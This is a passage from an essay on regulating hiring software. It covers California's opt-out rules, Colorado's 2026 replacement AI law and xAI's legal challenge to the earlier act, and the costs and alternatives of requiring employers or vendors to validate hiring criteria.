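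Of the rules in the table, only California's privacy regulations give much weight to whether a tool works. A covered business that replaces human judgement in hiring with software generally has to let applicants opt out. There is an exception if the business uses the software only to judge whether people can do the job, and the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The phone rule doesn't work, so the employer couldn't use this exception. But it could avoid offering an opt-out by letting applicants appeal to a person who can change the decision, and it could keep applying the rule to everyone who didn't opt out or appeal.

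Colorado's new AI law does not require employers to compare how groups fare or to use relevant criteria. The state's 2024 AI act contained a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but in May 2026 the state replaced it with a law that drops the duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an employer will have to tell a rejected applicant within 30 days what part the software played. The applicant can then ask to correct false personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision, as far as commercially reasonable.

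The reviewer must consider relevant evidence and may not default to the software's output. This would help someone like Dana if the reviewer looked at her bookkeeping. But employers don't have to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If the system records the wrong phone number, Dana can have it corrected, but she has no right to make the employer stop scoring phone numbers.

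Even these rights are uncertain. The AI company xAI challenged the earlier Colorado act in court, and the Justice Department moved to join the case in April 2026. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce that act or its replacement until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI doesn't have to file that request until after the attorney general makes formal rules. The Attorney General's Office published draft rules in August.

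### What would a general duty to validate cost?

A law could require every employer to show that its hiring rules predict good work, whether or not groups fare differently under them. The Guidelines give some idea of the paperwork this could involve. An opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 essential items of documentation for a study that correlates test scores with performance, and 19 for one that compares the content of a test with the content of the job. It quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who thinks the typical employer would find the requirements "incomprehensible" and mentions a popular 192-page guide to them. The opinion was written to attack the Guidelines, but the critics' concern about the burden on small firms is reasonable.

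Simpler paperwork wouldn't solve the statistical problem. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 takes data on about 190 people. A bakery that hires five people a year would need 38 years to collect that data, and it would probably change the test before then.

An easier option for the bakery is to ask applicants to bake a loaf. It can justify the test by comparing it with the job, which takes an afternoon to write up. The Guidelines allow this kind of evidence for skills. It doesn't work for a balloon game or a personality score, because neither resembles the job, and those are the tests employers are most likely to buy from a vendor.

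It would therefore make sense to put most of the duty on vendors. If a good study costs £200,000 and the vendor has 500 clients, the cost per client is £400, less than many firms spend on one job advertisement. The Guidelines already let an employer rely on someone else's study if the jobs are similar enough. But a vendor has a reason to publish only its best results, so clients or regulators would need to see the failures too. The vendor would also have to repeat part of the work after major updates, which could delay improvements to the software.

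A strict duty could make hiring worse if it applied only to software, because employers might go back to unstructured interviews, which predict performance much less well than structured ones. If the duty applied to every method, a manager who hired someone after an informal conversation would need a study of whether such conversations predict performance. Heriot also worries that heavy validation requirements discourage employers from trying new practices.

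Dismissal law offers a less burdensome model, because a tribunal can ask for a valid reason without asking for a statistical study. Australia has lighter rules for small businesses, which can follow a short code and whose employees must work for twelve months instead of six before they can claim unfair dismissal. For hiring, a similar law could require an employer to write down how each criterion relates to the job before using it. The bakery could do this in one sentence, but the requirement would rule out choosing applicants by their phone numbers, which have no connection to the job.

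Such a duty would still allow criteria that only sound sensible, such as a firm handshake. Lawmakers could require statistical evidence from vendors and large employers, which can afford it and reject the most people. Smaller employers would only have to give a written reason. The EU's AI Act already allows small and medium-sized companies some simpler documentation, and Cooley reports that the July amendment extended this to somewhat larger companies. Someone who agrees with Creel and Hellman that one firm's senseless rule wrongs nobody could oppose requiring even a written reason, but still support a duty on a vendor whose software screens applicants for a whole industry.
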